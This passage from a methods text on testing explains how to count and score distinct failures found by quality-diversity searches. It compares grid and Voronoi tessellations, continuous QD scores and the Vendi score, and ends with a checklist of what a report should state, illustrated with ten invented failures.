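A tester with a full log has a record of each test and can redraw the cell borders as often as needed, unlike a geographer, who often has only the totals that the census office publishes.

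### Comparing searches in one tessellation

Rankings of search methods can reverse with the resolution, so comparing methods that each use their own archive means little. Several papers therefore put all results in one archive after the searches end. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) measures coverage and mean score on an *N* by *N* grid over a hand-designed descriptor, because some of the methods learn their own descriptors. *AutoQD* (2025), which also learns its descriptors, does the same and calls the result the ground-truth QD score. In one environment, AutoQD scored 3.61 million and the best of the five other methods scored 1.83 million, although the archive did not use the descriptors that had guided AutoQD's search.

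Researchers still have to choose a descriptor for the common archive, and a method that searched with that descriptor has an advantage. The choice is easier to defend if they make it before the searches run.

The number of entries a method returns also affects its count. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Guo and colleagues scored every method in Voronoi archives of 512 or 1,024 cells. The methods based on MAP-Elites had searched with 10,000 or 40,000 cells, while the paper's own methods returned 1,024 solutions. If points are scattered uniformly at random over 512 equal cells, 1,024 points fill about 86% of the cells and 10,000 fill practically all of them.

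Lin and colleagues also varied how many solutions one of their methods returned. On the linear projection with 16 axes, increasing this number from 128 to 1,024 raised the QD score from 9,310 to 52,160. A set of 128 solutions could fill at most a quarter of the 512 cells. A fair comparison of failure searches would bin each search's full log and give every search the same number of runs.

Pooling runs raises the count as well, because different runs fill different cells. Biagiola and colleagues combined repeated runs to get several tests in each cell. A tester who reports a pooled count should also give the mean count per run.

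### Scores without cells

Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022), in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms*, start from what a user does with an archive. The user often wants a solution with a particular descriptor value, and will accept one somewhat farther away if it is better. Their continuous QD score simulates many such users:

1. Draw a random target in the descriptor space.
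2. Draw a random tolerance, which sets how much distance from the target matters.
3. Find the stored solution with the best trade-off between quality and distance.
4. Repeat many times and average the value of the best solutions.

If severity and distance are both scaled from 0 to 1, the trade-off can be written as severity − θ × distance, where a larger θ means a stricter user. The table applies this formula to the ten failures for a target at speed 0.3 and offset 0.3, next to D1.

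| θ | Best failure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C1 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | C1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | A2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | A2 | 0.82 |

The continuous QD score has no cell boundaries and changes smoothly if a failure moves slightly. Computing it requires a range for θ, which plays a role similar to cell width. D1 wins for no target unless θ exceeds about 9, because A4 is close to it and much more severe. Deleting D1 would leave the score unchanged, so the continuous QD score is no better than a grid at preserving a mild, rare fault.

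Kent and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require choosing a tolerance. For each target, it takes the solutions for which no other is both better and closer, and computes the area they dominate on a plot of quality against distance. For the same target, those solutions are C1, A2, A4 and D1. If the area extends to the largest distance on the map, D1 contributes about 1% of it, so the fault counts only slightly.

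Both measures combine diversity with severity. For diversity alone, a tester can use the Vendi score mentioned in the previous section. Lin and colleagues compute it in three steps. They first calculate the similarity of every pair of solutions as exp(−distance² / σ²), which gives an *n* by *n* table for *n* solutions. They divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is then:

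Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

The score is *n* for *n* completely different items and 1 for *n* copies of the same item. Following earlier work, Lin and colleagues set σ² to *d*/6 for *d* axes. With two axes, A2 and B1 then count as 1.83 items, and A4 and D1 as 1.02. The score depends on σ, so readers need to know σ to interpret it.

Vendi score and coverage ranked methods differently on the linear projection with 16 axes, and Lin and colleagues also found this with eight axes. Their SSoM is a smoothed version of the method that assigns many target points to a small set of solutions.

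| Search | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-MAEGA | 99.3% | 9.25 |
| CMA-MEGA | 97.3% | 7.34 |
| SQUAD | 69.8% | 9.17 |
| SSoM | 67.5% | 9.25 |

CMA-MEGA is second on coverage and last of these four on the Vendi score. Coverage counts a cell once whether it holds one solution or a hundred, whereas the Vendi score falls when most of the solutions crowd together. A test team should use coverage to see how much of the map contains failures, and the Vendi score if it will work through the list of failures, because near-copies waste its time.

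### What to state in a report

Readers can check a count of distinct failures only if the report states the choices behind it. The table lists these choices and the problem readers face when each one is omitted.

| What to state | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Descriptor, range of each axis, and the number and treatment of values outside it | Coverage from two reports may refer to different maps |
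| Interval widths, or the number of Voronoi cells with the saved centres and seed | Nobody can repeat the count, even with the log |
| Severity at which a run counts as a failure | Filled cells may hold near misses or successes |
| Runs, failures found, number of repeated searches, and whether the count pools them | The count may simply follow the budget |
| Counts at three or more widths, each with the lowest and highest value over shifts or seeds | One number may be an accident of the boundaries |
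| A figure without cells, such as the Vendi score, and its kernel width | Crowding within and between neighbouring cells stays hidden |
| The result of repairing some faults and rerunning the log | The count describes cells, with no evidence about causes |

Readers can detect some omissions by arithmetic. As explained earlier, a count close to the number of cells or the number of failures carries little information. A reader who knows both numbers can also use the formula for random scatter to calculate the count expected by chance. For example, 800 failures scattered at random on a 50 by 50 grid would fill about 685 cells, so a report of 690 distinct failures from 800 would be close to chance.

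A result with one width and no log is harder to judge. The reader can look for signs that the researchers chose the width after seeing the results, such as an unusual number of intervals or unexplained differences in that number between similar experiments. If the archive is public, the reader can at least merge its cells in twos along each axis and count again, because the merged grid is nested with the original. With two axes, a count that falls to about a quarter suggests that the failures fill an area. A count that hardly changes suggests separate groups, or failures so sparse that few have neighbours.

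For the ten invented failures, the core of a good report would fit into a few lines:

- The search found ten failures, on axes from 0 to 1 with no values outside the range.
- The mean count over all grid positions is 4.1 at a width of 0.4, 5.1 at 0.2 and 7.1 at 0.1. At 0.2 it varies from 4 to 6.
- Three failures, A2, B1 and C1, keep a cell in every position at a width of 0.2. Any minimum distance from 0.15 to 0.54 also leaves three.
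- After repairs for the causes of these three, nine of the ten logged failures no longer occur. D1 still does.

The last line reveals the fourth fault, which no tessellation had identified reliably. Finding it required rerunning the whole log, because D1 is not among the elites of the 5 by 5 archive. A tester with thousands of logged failures can plot the same check as a curve, as Vassiliades and colleagues did for robots in settings that the search had not seen. The curve shows the share of rerun failures that still exceed each severity threshold. Failures that remain severe after the repair are the ones to examine next, wherever they lie on the map.
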